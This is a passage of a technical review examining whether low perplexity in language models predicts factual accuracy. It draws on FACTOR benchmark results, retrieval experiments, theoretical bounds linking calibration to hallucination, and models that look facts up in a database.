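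For each model, they used 100 true-false pairs that it had ranked correctly and 100 that it had ranked incorrectly, with three continuations per pair. This gave 1,200 continuations in total, of which they dropped 14.5 percent because the text was malformed or the false version did not contradict the true one. They then weighted the two groups to match each model's accuracy on the full benchmark.

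| | GPT-J-6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 59.5% | 54.3% |
| True | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| False | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| True, as a share of true and false | 24.8% | 38.8% |
| Same share, for pairs ranked correctly | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Same share, for pairs ranked incorrectly | 10.5% | 4.6% |

A model was much more likely to state a fact correctly in its own text when it had ranked the pair correctly, which is good evidence that FACTOR measures something relevant to writing. But ranking is clearly easier than writing, since even OPT-66B was wrong in more than half of its relevant continuations about facts it had ranked correctly.

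Muhlgay and colleagues conclude that FACTOR reflects factuality better than perplexity does when the two disagree. Of OPT-66B's relevant claims, 38.8 percent were true, compared with 24.8 percent of GPT-J-6B's. OPT-66B did better because it stated the fact correctly more often and avoided the subject a little less. However, the two models stated falsehoods in nearly equal shares of all their continuations, so they may be about equally bad for a user who counts false statements per page.

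The 14-point gap is also uncertain. More than half of the continuations were neutral, and the three continuations of each prompt are probably similar. A rough calculation gives a standard error between five and nine points, depending on how similar they are, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller than 14 points.

Even a precise result would cover only one pair of models, which Muhlgay and colleagues chose because the two had similar perplexities but very different FACTOR scores. OPT-66B also has eleven times as many parameters as the other model, so choosing by size would have given the same result as choosing by FACTOR score. A stronger check would use many pairs, including some in which the smaller model has the better FACTOR score.

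*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with a method that limits what they can learn from any single document often wrote text with lower perplexity but a lower FActScore.

### How training data can cause the disagreement

GPT-J-6B reaches about the same perplexity as OPT-66B with a small fraction of the parameters, most likely because its training data prepared it better for Wikipedia text. Muhlgay and colleagues found that the GPT-Neo family scored highest on questions from Wikipedia, where its 20-billion-parameter model scored 58.0 percent, slightly above OPT-66B. The OPT family scored highest on questions from Reuters articles, where OPT-66B scored 68.1 percent. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that the families' different data sources suit different domains.

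Training data can lower a model's perplexity on Wikipedia by including more text written like Wikipedia, which helps the model predict headings, dates and stock phrases, or by including more of the facts Wikipedia contains. Only the added facts should help much on FACTOR, because its true and false sentences share nearly all of their wording. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found, across six checkpoints of one model, the same link between a fact's frequency and its recall that Gu and colleagues had found in nanochat. Two data mixtures can therefore produce the same average loss even if one repeats the tested facts more often.

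To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to change the training data and keep everything else fixed. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, though they studied in-context learning rather than factual accuracy. They trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a mainly Korean language model, on seven separate sources of text. All the models had 1.3 billion parameters and the same vocabulary, and the researchers measured each model's perplexity on the same 70,000 held-out examples, 10,000 from each source.

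The last column of the table gives exact-match scores on KorQuAD, a reading test. Each prompt contains a passage from Korean Wikipedia, a question about it and four solved examples. Since the answer is in the passage, the test does not measure recall of facts.

| Training text | Perplexity, all sources | Perplexity, encyclopedias | Correct on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152.4 | 108.2 | 50.7% |
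| Community forums | 170.9 | 142.2 | 3.1% |
| Question-and-answer site | 187.8 | 141.5 | 4.9% |
| Comments | 225.4 | 239.4 | 14.7% |
| Five public datasets | 226.0 | 136.0 | 30.2% |
| News | 234.8 | 156.3 | 0.1% |
| Encyclopedias | 549.4 | 73.1 | 0.7% |

The forum model has the second-lowest perplexity overall but almost completely fails the test. The model trained on five public datasets does far better, although its loss is 0.28 nats higher. Perplexity rankings also depend strongly on the test text. The encyclopedia model has the lowest perplexity of the seven on encyclopedias but the highest on all sources together, mainly because its perplexity on comments is 5,890. Its low perplexity on encyclopedias does not help it answer questions about Wikipedia passages.

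Some models trained on mixed sources have nearly the same perplexity as models trained on a single source. A model trained on forums and news has a perplexity of 154.2, close to the blog model's 152.4, but scores 9.0 percent on the questions, compared with the blog model's 50.7 percent. In another pair, the blog model scores lower. It has only 27 billion tokens of distinct text, a perplexity of 165.6 and a score of 10.9 percent, while a model trained on the question-and-answer site and encyclopedias has a perplexity of 164.7 and scores 42.1 percent. Shin and colleagues discourage direct comparisons between single-source and mixed-source perplexities, because a mixed-source model has trained on more of the kinds of text in the test. The same caution applies to models from different developers, whose data also overlap with any test text to different degrees.

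The failing models mostly seem unable to pick up a task from a few examples, so these huge gaps probably don't reflect differences in knowledge. The gaps became much smaller when Shin and colleagues trained the models further on each task. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much training data affects factual recall, but it shows that models with the same size and nearly the same loss can get different test scores because of their training data alone. Within a single training run, perplexity and test scores were again well correlated.

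### Likelihood as evidence of truth

FACTOR is still based on likelihood, since it uses the same token probabilities as perplexity, but comparing sentences mostly removes the effect of the wording they share. When two sentences differ only in a year, the result depends almost entirely on the probabilities of the two years and of any words that follow.

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tried a related comparison on single statements. Their method has no false version to compare with. It keeps the statement y fixed and computes its likelihood after two different instructions, one describing factual statements and one describing non-factual statements:

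evidence = log q(y | factual) − log q(y | non-factual)

They divide by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of instructions. Unusual words make a statement improbable after both instructions in a pair, which cancels much of their effect.

Srey and colleagues tested this on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They measured how often a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, where 50 percent is chance. Plain perplexity reached 72 percent in English and averaged 64 percent over all eight languages, while the contrast reached 78 and 69 percent. Perplexity alone therefore carries some information about truth, and the contrast improves it moderately. The gain was only about two points in Hindi and Thai, where both methods were weak. Asking the model directly whether the statement was true, and comparing the probabilities of "True" and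 "False", worked about as well as the contrast on average. The study compares statements under one model, so its results can't be used to predict which of two models will make fewer errors.

### FACTOR on newer models

Muhlgay and colleagues tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, which are now several generations old. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) ran FACTOR on more recent base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Qwen2 or Qwen2.5 models. These typically scored between 60 and 70 percent, so they ranked a false completion above the true one in about a third of the questions. The scores are not strictly comparable with the older ones, because Wu and colleagues averaged the log-probability over both the context and the completion. This changes the correction for length when the four completions have different numbers of tokens.

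Wu and colleagues studied how much factual accuracy a model loses when developers turn it into a search component, so they did not compare FACTOR scores with perplexity on a corpus. Researchers also still use FACTOR on older models. For example, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a way of choosing output words on the original LLaMA models and Gemma-7B. The disagreement between perplexity and FACTOR rankings is therefore much better established for models up to 2022 than for current ones.

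A rerun would also have to account for contamination. The Wikipedia questions come from articles that the original models had not seen, but a newer model may well have trained on them. It could then assign a higher probability to the true sentence because it had memorized the wording. Memorization would also lower its perplexity on those articles, so the two measures might agree better than they would on new text.

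### Adding retrieval to a finished model

Developers can lower a model's perplexity without further training by letting it search a collection of text. This makes retrieval a useful test case, because any change comes from the retrieved text.

Every eight tokens, Muhlgay and colleagues ran a keyword search of Wikipedia, excluding the test articles, with the last 32 tokens as the query. They put the passage it found in front of the model's input. FACTOR accuracy rose for every GPT-Neo and OPT model they tried, but the relative gains were smaller than the relative improvements in perplexity that the method's developers had reported on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

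This comparison is only suggestive, because percentage changes in perplexity and accuracy are on different scales and were measured on different texts. But there is good reason to expect smaller gains on FACTOR. A passage about Nauru makes the word "Nauru" easier to predict in the true sentence and in most of the false ones. This lowers perplexity, but the passage changes how the model ranks the sentences only if it also helps predict the detail that differs between them.

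### The kNN-LM

The kNN-LM, or k-nearest-neighbor language model, works with single tokens instead of passages. It first runs the language model over a collection of text and stores, for every position, the model's internal representation of the preceding words together with the token that came next. At each step of prediction it looks up the stored positions most similar to the current one and builds a second set of probabilities from their next tokens. It then mixes the two:

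P(w) = λ · P_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) · P_LM(w)

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether the resulting drop in perplexity also improves the text the model writes. They used GPT-2-small, fine-tuned on WikiText-103, with 117 million stored positions from the same training text and λ = 0.25. Perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6, which is a 0.16-nat drop in loss. They then gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 passages and let it write the next 150.

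| Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 14.8 | 12.6 |
| Similarity to human text (MAUVE, higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity of the written text under a GPT-3 model (lower is better) | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| Overlap of names with the real continuation (F1, higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Three English teachers and editors also compared 45 pairs of texts, judging grammar, fluency, consistency and logic. They preferred the text without retrieval 51 percent of the time. The choice was often hard, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. Another model, TRIME, which learns to use retrieval during training, gave similar results. Its perplexity fell from 17.0 to 15.5, but its text did not improve.

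This is fairly indirect evidence about factual errors. The evaluators did not check facts, and the overlap of names is a crude substitute, because a true continuation can mention people who do not appear in the original article. GPT-2-small also writes poor text. One of its continuations described a person born in 1584 who was still alive in 1742, and a modest improvement in accuracy could easily go unnoticed among such errors.

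Retrieval raised the probability of the correct next token in only 42 percent of cases and lowered it in the other 58 percent. The average loss still improved because the mixture limits how much retrieval can raise the loss on any token but allows much larger reductions. Even if retrieval gives the correct token no probability, the mixture keeps 75 percent of the model's own probability, so the loss on that token rises by at most −log 0.75, or 0.29 nats. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 and retrieval gives it 1, the mixture gives it about 0.25, and the loss falls by 5.5 nats. That reduction is greater than the largest possible increase across 19 other tokens. When the model writes a long text, however, it has to choose every token, and Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that slightly worse predictions for most tokens cancel the benefit. They also found that the retrieved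 probabilities became less certain, relative to the model's own, as the model wrote more text and searched with its own words.

Some of the perplexity gain from nearest-neighbor retrieval does not reflect new information. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) studied the gain when the stored text is the model's own training data, and found that combining two of the model's internal representations recovered 55 percent of it without retrieval. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) found that retrieval worsened GPT-2's predictions of low-frequency tokens on WikiText-103, so it may also worsen predictions of rare words, which include many names.

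Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, repeated the test with stronger models and actual questions. Their stored text had 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews. In the table, each arrow goes from the result for the model alone to the result with retrieval, and perplexities are per word.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Natural Questions score | HotpotQA score |
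|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.63 → 9.74 | 23.2 → 22.5 | 22.7 → 22.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.70 → 9.32 | 23.6 → 24.0 | 25.1 → 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.72 → 9.29 | 20.6 → 20.6 | 21.0 → 20.8 |

Perplexity fell for every model, but the scores barely moved, although both sets of questions come from Wikipedia. The drops in loss were small, between 0.04 and 0.09 nats per word. If the rate from the FACTOR models applied here, drops of that size would raise scores by only one to three points, so the lack of improvement is weaker evidence against a link between loss and accuracy than it first appears.

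Geng and colleagues removed this doubt with a second experiment, in which the retrieved tokens always included the correct answer. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity on Natural Questions then fell from 112.6 to 8.9, a 2.5-nat drop in loss, and the score rose from 23.6 to 46.4. On HotpotQA, perplexity fell from 158.3 to 8.2 and the score rose from 25.1 to 49.9. Retrieval clearly can improve answers, but both scores stayed below 50 even with the correct answer available.

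The mixing formula accounts for part of this. Geng and colleagues gave retrieval a weight of at most 0.3. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a wrong answer and almost none to the correct one. Even if every retrieved token is correct, the mixture assigns about 0.30 to the correct answer and 0.35 to the wrong one. The loss on the correct answer is much lower, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

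This weakness may be specific to adding retrieval after training. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) reports that models that learn during training to look facts up also have lower perplexity than standard models. In *Co-LMLM* (2026), a later version of the idea, factual precision improved as well.

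## How many false statements a low loss allows

Developers measure loss on text that people wrote, not on text the model would write itself. The model's false statements raise the loss only because the probability it assigns to them is unavailable for real text, and this increase can be very small.

### Mixing a good model with a bad one

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, make the point for models that generate images. Take a very good model G and a bad model B that produces only noise, and mix them so that 99 percent of the images come from B. For any real image x,

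−log(0.01 · G(x) + 0.99 · B(x)) ≤ −log G(x) + log 100

The mixture's loss is therefore at most log 100, or 4.61 nats per image, above the good model's, although almost everything it generates is noise. Losses on 32 by 32 pixel images can differ between models by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.61 is too small to notice. If B instead reproduces training images, 99 percent of the mixture's output looks real, however good or bad G is, and the mixture's loss is still at most 4.61 nats above G's.

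Suppose a language model chooses at random before each document. Half the time it writes exactly as people do, and half the time it makes every statement false. Each real document then gets half the probability that a perfect model would give it, which raises the total loss on the document by log 2, or 0.69 nats. Over 500 tokens, this adds 0.0014 nats per token and raises perplexity by 0.14 percent. If the model instead chooses separately for each of 20 statements in the document, the loss rises by 0.69 nats for each statement. This adds 0.028 nats per token and raises perplexity by 2.8 percent.

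The table extends the calculation to other shares of false statements, with the increase in perplexity in brackets.

| Share of false output | Added loss per token, one choice per document | Added loss per token, one choice per statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002 nats (0.02%) | 0.0042 nats (0.4%) |
| 50% | 0.0014 nats (0.14%) | 0.028 nats (2.8%) |
| 90% | 0.0046 nats (0.46%) | 0.092 nats (9.6%) |

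The 0.028 nats of loss from getting every second statement wrong is about equal to the loss gap between GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B in the FACTOR study. A gap of that size could come from a large difference in truthfulness or from slightly better predictions of punctuation.

These models are hypothetical, and training would not favor them, since the version without false statements has a slightly lower loss. But real training does tend to spread probability broadly. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to data that lay in separate clusters, and minimizing the loss gave a curve wide enough to cover all the clusters and the empty space between them. The loss rises sharply when a model gives a real example almost no probability, but only slightly when it gives some probability to things that never occur. A model too limited to fit the data exactly will therefore tend to produce some things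 that don't occur.

A bad mixture can still be useful for completing part of a real example. Theis and colleagues consider tasks such as filling in missing parts of an image. The good model assigns the visible pixels a much higher probability than the noise model does, so its weight in the mixture rises from 1 percent to nearly 100. Similarly, the language model that chooses once per document will continue a true opening truthfully, because its false half would never have produced that opening. A question alone doesn't favor either half, so the answer is still false half the time. If the model chooses anew for each statement, even a long and accurate prompt doesn't make the next statement more likely to be true.

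### The guarantee from a small excess loss

A low enough loss does limit how many false statements a model can make. Let P be the distribution of real text, Q the model's, and A any set of texts, such as the false ones. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + √(KL(P, Q) / 2)

So the model's share of false statements is at most the share in real text plus a term that depends on the excess loss. This loss is summed over the whole stretch of text, not averaged per token.

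Suppose the excess loss is 0.02 nats per token. A ten-token statement then has a total excess loss of 0.2 nats, and the inequality adds √0.1, or 0.32, to the share of such statements that are false in real text. If that share is 2 percent, at most 34 percent of the model's statements can be false when they follow real text. The added term grows to 1 for 100-token statements and 2.2 for 500-token statements. A share can't exceed 1, so the inequality sets no useful limit at these lengths.

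A sharper limit applies if the real text contains no false statements at all:

Q(A) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(P, Q))

This gives a limit of 18 percent for the ten-token statement and 99.995 percent for a 500-token document. An excess loss of log 2 allows a false share of one half, which is exactly the share in the half-false model above, so no tighter limit can be derived from the loss alone.

The guarantee is also hard to use. Keeping Pinsker's added term below five percentage points for a ten-token statement requires an excess loss below 0.0005 nats per token. Nobody knows the entropy of English anywhere near that precisely, so a developer can't tell whether a model meets the condition. Even if the developer knew the average excess loss, it might be higher on factual statements.

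### Calibration and facts seen only once

The mixture argument shows what a low loss permits. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study what training for prediction makes unavoidable. They consider "arbitrary" facts, which no rule determines, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should predict "sandwich" after "tuna" because people write such sentences. But a model that generates these sentences itself will mostly be making up the events they describe, and researchers call such plausible fabrications hallucinations.

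The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Kalai and Vempala define calibration similarly for language models. A model is calibrated if, for any probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in real text. They apply the definition to facts rather than tokens because one fact can be worded in many ways. Miscalibration is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

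Calibration is a weak requirement. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability is calibrated, although its loss is terrible.

Their simplest lower bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

false share ≥ S − M − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of statements in the training data, S is the number of facts that occur exactly once in that data, divided by n, and M is the miscalibration. F is the number of facts, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. The last two terms are negligible if the training data is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, which leaves S minus M.

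Facts seen once matter because they show how much is still missing from the data. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 training statements about lunches report a lunch that occurs only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 percent of further real statements would then report a lunch that is not in the training data.
2. A calibrated model has to give unseen lunches about the same total probability, 20 percent.
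3. The model has no way to tell which unseen lunches really happened, and nearly all conceivable ones did not. Almost all of the 20 percent therefore goes to false statements.

S is the percentage of training statements, not distinct facts, whose fact occurs only once. If 200 of 1,000 statements each describe a different lunch and the other 800 describe 100 more lunches eight times each, two thirds of the distinct lunches occur only once, but S is still 20 percent.

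The bound differs by type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about lunches occur only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it reports. Books and articles usually appear in several places, so the bound does not predict that a model will invent references. It does not predict mistakes in arithmetic either. These errors must have other causes. A model may invent references, for example, because it lacks the capacity to store so many titles.

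### How minimizing loss leads to calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know", and give a simple reason to expect calibration. Let A be the set of responses to which the model gives more than a certain threshold probability. They measure miscalibration at this one threshold by δ = |Q(A) − P(A)|. Now multiply the probability of every response in A by a factor s and rescale so that all probabilities again sum to 1. The loss becomes

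L(s) = L(1) − P(A) · log s + log(s · Q(A) + 1 − Q(A))

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is Q(A) − P(A). If Q(A) and P(A) differ, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model is not at a minimum. If a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training should leave δ small.

The argument requires the loss to be at a minimum, but a loss can be low without being at one. If responses in A make up 40 percent of real text but only 30 percent of the model's output, the best choice of s lowers the loss by only 0.023 nats per response. Kalai and Vempala give the more extreme example of a model that outputs the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise writes normally. It states falsehoods less than 1 percent of the time, yet its loss per document is at most log 100 higher than if it always wrote normally. So a model with a low loss may or may not make errors.

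OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that real models are calibrated before further training. But choosing among four options is a much narrower task than generating statements, and Kalai and Vempala concede that the kind of calibration they define is infeasible to measure for many models.

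### Errors in generation and errors in classification

Kalai and colleagues derive their bound from a simpler task, telling valid responses from errors. Let E be the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid responses. They use the model as a classifier that labels a response valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, and test it on an equal mix of real text and errors drawn at random. If c is the share it gets wrong, then

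error rate ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof is short:

1. Suppose a share a of all possible errors lies above the threshold. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates these errors with a total probability of at least a.
2. Suppose a share b of real text lies below the threshold. The model then puts at least b − δ of its probability below the threshold too.
3. Valid responses below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to errors.
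4. Half of the test consists of errors and half of real text, so c = (a + b)/2. Adding the results of steps 1 and 3 gives the bound.

If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, for example, no classifier can separate the true date from the 364 false ones, and c is close to one half. Unless the model declines to answer, it will nearly always be wrong. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues again obtain a floor near S, with S now counting prompts that occur exactly once with a real answer. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, they expect errors on at least 20 percent. The full formula also subtracts (35 + 6 log N)/√N for N training examples. With 20 percent singletons, the floor before subtracting δ is about 18 percent for 100 million examples and about 8 percent for one million.

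The inequality also covers errors from models that are too weak. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun that decides it came too early. It gets at least half of such cases wrong. A better model has a lower loss and avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help with unseen birthdays. Two calibrated models trained on the same data have the same lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts, even if one has a much lower loss.

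The missing facts raise held-out loss only slightly. The best possible prediction of an unseen birthday gives 365 dates equal probability, for a loss of 5.9 nats, while a model that gave the correct date probability 1 would have zero loss. If a fifth of birthday statements concern unseen people, the average added loss is 1.2 nats per birthday. With one birthday in every 500 tokens, that is 0.0024 nats per token. In principle, a model that matched real text exactly would avoid both this loss and the errors, but its training data would have to contain every fact.

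### Assumptions and objections

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data contains only true statements, drawn independently, with at most one fact per document. Relaxing the first assumption should only increase the number of false statements, since models also repeat errors from their data. Kalai and Vempala allow that other features of real text might reduce the lower bound, for instance that documents usually contain many facts.

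A stronger assumption is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, but real facts often follow patterns. If someone eats lunch at the same place every day, a model that learned the habit would make fewer false statements about where that person ate.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original framework counts a statement as true only if it occurs in the source. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as false. Under nearly the same assumptions as the original, they also prove that almost all the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data falls on false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore reduces false statements only if the model also generates fewer new statements.

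A language model with a low loss can't only repeat its training data, because its loss on any new document would then be infinite. But it can repeat training data 99 percent of the time and sample from an ordinary model the other 1 percent. By the argument of Theis and colleagues, the loss of this mixture is at most 4.61 nats per document higher than the ordinary model's.

Das and Srivastava's experiment is less convincing than their proof because it tested whether texts were plausible, not whether they were true. They trained simple word-sequence models on about 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new texts closely tracked the share that judges rejected. The judges only had to say whether a text could be a review.

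*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that better calibration does not fix errors caused by a wrong internal picture of the world. A model can suppress bad answers without learning good ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) discusses the bound alongside a related result by Kalavasis and colleagues that a model must lose much of the variety in its output to bring errors below a critical rate.

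Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that errors are inevitable, because a system with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and otherwise reply "I don't know" without ever being wrong. Their claim concerns base models, and they attribute the errors of finished assistants partly to grading that rewards guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and this incentive as causes but do not separate the two empirically.

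Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound by varying how often facts repeat in the training data. In simple models of movie facts, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent as S went from 0 to 100 percent. The increase fits the theory, but the exact relation varied a good deal with the model and the data, so they don't use the bound to predict error rates.

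They then deliberately made calibration worse. They fine-tuned T5-small on 10,000 synthetic biographies with S at about 28 percent, and in the last stage of training repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times. The rate of false statements in free writing fell by roughly 40 percent, while the divergence between the model's probabilities and the data rose. That divergence compares the total probabilities of groups of statements, so it is not the held-out loss, but the result does show that a worse statistical fit can accompany fewer falsehoods. The effect was less reliable in GPT-2, which is closer in design to current language models. Repeating examples late in training increased GPT-2's false statements, and repeating examples early reduced false statements by only 8 to 10 percent.

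Without the repetition, T5-small kept getting better at completing prompts with facts such as a person's birthday, but its free writing was still false more often than with the repetition. Further training to lower the loss improved one measure of factual accuracy but did little to improve the other.

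## Loss measured on the words that carry facts

Average loss over all tokens can hide a change in loss on the few tokens that state a fact. An example is a 20-token passage in which 3 tokens give a date, scored by two models with invented losses in nats per token.

| | 17 other tokens | 3 fact-bearing tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.30 |
| Model B | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.22 |

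Model B has the lower average loss, but it gives each token of the date a probability of 1.0 percent, compared with A's 1.8 percent, so it gives the whole date about a sixth of the probability that A does. B's total loss on the other 17 tokens is 3.4 nats lower than A's. Its loss on the date could therefore rise to 5.1 nats per token before A had the lower average. B would then give each token of the date about a third of the probability that A does.

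If fact-bearing tokens make up a share f of the text, the loss gap between two models is

ΔL = (1 − f) · ΔL(other tokens) + f · ΔL(fact-bearing tokens)

In the example, f is 15 percent. In *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026), a language model wrote encyclopedia-style paragraphs from two databases, and database values made up 22 percent of the tokens in one set and 13 percent in the other. Ordinary web text probably has a smaller share, so its average loss would depend even less on facts.

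An obvious remedy is to average only over the fact-bearing tokens, but researchers first have to find them.

### Finding the fact-bearing tokens

The simplest way to find the words that carry facts is to run a named-entity recognizer, a program that finds the names of people, places, organizations and so on. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used one that distinguishes eleven kinds of names and seven kinds of values, such as dates and amounts. They read 50 documents and estimated that it misses about 13 percent of the names. They suspect that most of the missed names are rare, which would be a problem for measuring knowledge because models are worst at recalling facts about rare subjects.

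A recognizer also marks names that state no fact. In "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio", the recognizer marks both names, but predicting "Napoleon" only means guessing whom the sentence is about. If the name appears again later, the model can copy it. The recognizer also misses words that carry facts but are not names, such as "actor" in "Jaideep Sahni is an Indian actor".

A more selective method marks only the values of facts that fit the form "entity, relation, value", for example "Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769". Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, did this for about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia:

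1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marks the facts in a small set of passages.
2. A smaller model, trained briefly on these marks, filters them. It discards a fact if its entity or relation is among the 10 percent that are hardest to predict.
3. Another small model learns from the remaining marks and annotates the whole text, which yields 54.6 million facts.

The filter is necessary because GPT-4o sees the whole passage while annotating, so it marks some facts that nobody could predict from the preceding words. The resulting database is still noisy. When one trained model looked up the year the footballer Ko Itakura joined a club, it got back the club's name. The format also excludes many facts, such as whether someone accepted or declined a position, or why a war began.

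Crespin and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from an existing database. They have GPT-5 mini write paragraphs about selected facts, then check that each value appears in the text exactly as stored. This makes the marks reliable, but the text is artificial and may contain other facts that nobody marked.

FACTOR avoids having to mark the words that carry facts by comparing a true sentence with slightly altered versions, so the words that differ identify the fact. But changing one word also changes how well a model predicts the words after it. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the perplexity difference between two such texts falls on the changed words. They tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on grammar, ambiguity and stereotypes. The changed words contributed more than other words but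 did not account for the whole difference, and on the two grammar tasks they accounted for at most half of it. In several tasks, the final period also contributed.

Scoring only the changed words therefore leaves out some of the evidence, while scoring the whole sentence also includes effects of style. Prins and colleagues did not test factual sentences, for which the proportions could be quite different.

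### Models that look facts up

Zhao and colleagues used their marks to train models that look facts up instead of memorizing them. Later versions of the paper call these Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs). Before a marked value, the training text contains a database query with the entity and relation, followed by the value the database returns. The model learns to write the query, but the training loss omits the returned value, so training does little to make the model memorize it. The original text then continues with the same value, which the model can copy.

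These extra tokens make ordinary perplexity hard to compare, so Zhao and colleagues report three versions. To see how they differ, suppose that Model A from the example above could look up the date. The total loss on its query is 5 nats. If the database returns the correct date, the loss on the date is 0.1 nats per token. If it returns a wrong date, the loss on the correct date is 8 nats per token, because the model gives a high probability to copying the wrong one.

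| Perplexity | What it counts | Where the queries come from | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the text | no queries | 2.30 |
| Static | the text | the annotations, with correct values | 1.72 |
| Dynamic | the text | the model | 1.72 if the lookup works, 2.90 if it returns a wrong date |
| Normalized | the text and the queries | the annotations | 1.97 |

All versions divide the loss by the 20 tokens of the original text. In the normalized version, a lookup lowers the loss only if the query adds less than the 11.7 nats that the lookup removes from the date.

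No version of perplexity is entirely fair to the standard model. Static perplexity gives the LMLM the right answer without any penalty. Dynamic perplexity uses the model's own queries, but Zhao and colleagues force these at the annotated positions, which reveals that a value comes next. Normalized perplexity includes the queries in the score but appears to supply the annotated value after each one, so it doesn't test whether the database contains the fact.

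Zhao and colleagues trained four pairs of models, each with one LMLM and one standard model, from scratch on the same Wikipedia text. On held-out articles, the LMLMs had lower perplexity than the standard models on all three versions of the measure, and their dynamic perplexity was 1.98 points lower on average. The researchers then measured FActScore on 100 biographies and accuracy on T-REx, a set of 11,615 short statements with a missing word. A completion counts as correct if the missing word is among the first five words the model writes.

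| Model | FActScore: standard | LMLM | LMLM without database | T-REx: standard | LMLM | LMLM without database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 10.7 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 54.6 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2, 176M | 10.1 | 30.6 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 54.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 14.4 | 23.9 | 10.4 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 36.4 |
| Llama 2, 382M | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |

Lower perplexity goes with better factual precision here, as expected when the improvement comes from the tokens that carry facts. The LMLMs were no better than the standard models on general tests of language understanding, so the gain is specific to facts.

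But higher precision did not mean many fewer false statements. Multiplying the number of claims per biography by the share without support gives a rough count of unsupported claims. That count is about 21 for both 176-million-parameter models, although the LMLM's FActScore is three times as high. For the largest pair, it falls from about 27 to 23. Lookups mostly added true claims to the biographies and removed few false ones.

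The gains also depend on how answers are scored. For the largest pair, T-REx accuracy rose by 6.1 points when the correct answer could be any of the first five words, but by only 0.1 points when it had to be the first word.

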